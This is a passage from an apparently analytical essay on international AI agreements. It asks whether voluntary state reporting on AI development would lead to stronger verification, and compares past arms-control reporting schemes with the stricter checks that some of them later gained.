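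The incentives would have to be correspondingly large. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) notes that the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies help their members with peaceful uses of the technology, and suggests that an AI agreement could share safe applications. That might attract states without frontier developers, but the United States and China already have such applications.

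States can agree to inspections without a treaty. In the Stockholm Document of 1986, which was only politically binding, 35 European and North American states accepted inspections of military activities with no right to refuse them. The AI scheme would stop resembling Wassenaar if states could no longer refuse a check. States would still be free to report what they like if their reports were compared with satellite images, if they attached an evaluator's statement, or if they invited another government to visit, but not if they had to accept a permanent monitor or compulsory inspections.

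### Whether declarations lead to verification

Supporters of voluntary reporting can argue that it would make stronger checks easier to add later. Barnett wants the United States and China to share information partly as a foundation for a later verification regime. The technical case is good, because compute accounting starts from a declared list of work, Kimpson's monitor has to be shown permitted work before it can recognise anything else, and inspectors need a list of sites. Inspectors could also compare several years of past reports with a company's logs, and a government that had lied in those reports would have to keep its later claims consistent with them.

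The opposing worry is that governments would cite the reports as proof that they had dealt with the problem, and legislators would mistake a blank form for evidence. Both have happened in arms control.

| Reporting scheme | Later checks |
| --- | --- |
| Notices of European military exercises, from 1975 | Compulsory inspections from 1986 |
| Voluntary reports of nuclear trade to the IAEA, from 1993 | Part of a legal duty from 1997, with wider access for inspectors, in states that accept it |
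| Biological declarations, from 1987 | None (talks on a verification protocol collapsed in 2001) |
| UN Register of Conventional Arms, from 1991 | None, apart from comparing importers' and exporters' returns |
| Wassenaar reports, from 1996 | None |

Two of the five became much stricter, though all five are well-known cases and a different selection might give a different proportion. In both, something outside the reporting scheme seems to have caused the change. European states agreed to inspections after Mikhail Gorbachev came to power and Soviet policy changed. The IAEA gained wider powers after inspectors discovered in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a nuclear weapons programme while declaring its other facilities. Reporting did not create the political will for inspections in either case, but when it appeared, governments already had agreed forms and definitions to build on.

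The clearest warning comes from the biological weapons talks, where the United States rejected a draft protocol in 2001 after more than six years of work. It argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put commercial and defence secrets at risk. Members still exchange their declarations. It would be unfair to blame the declarations for the failure, since the United States objected to the inspections themselves, but fourteen years of exchanging declarations had not overcome those objections.

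Voluntary returns therefore seem unlikely either to produce verification on their own or to prevent it. The danger of false assurance is easier to reduce. Each entry could name who checked it or state that nobody did. Governments could also agree at the start to try one new check every two years, beginning with evaluators' statements. If a government refused every trial, the others would at least learn not to base a stricter agreement on its returns.
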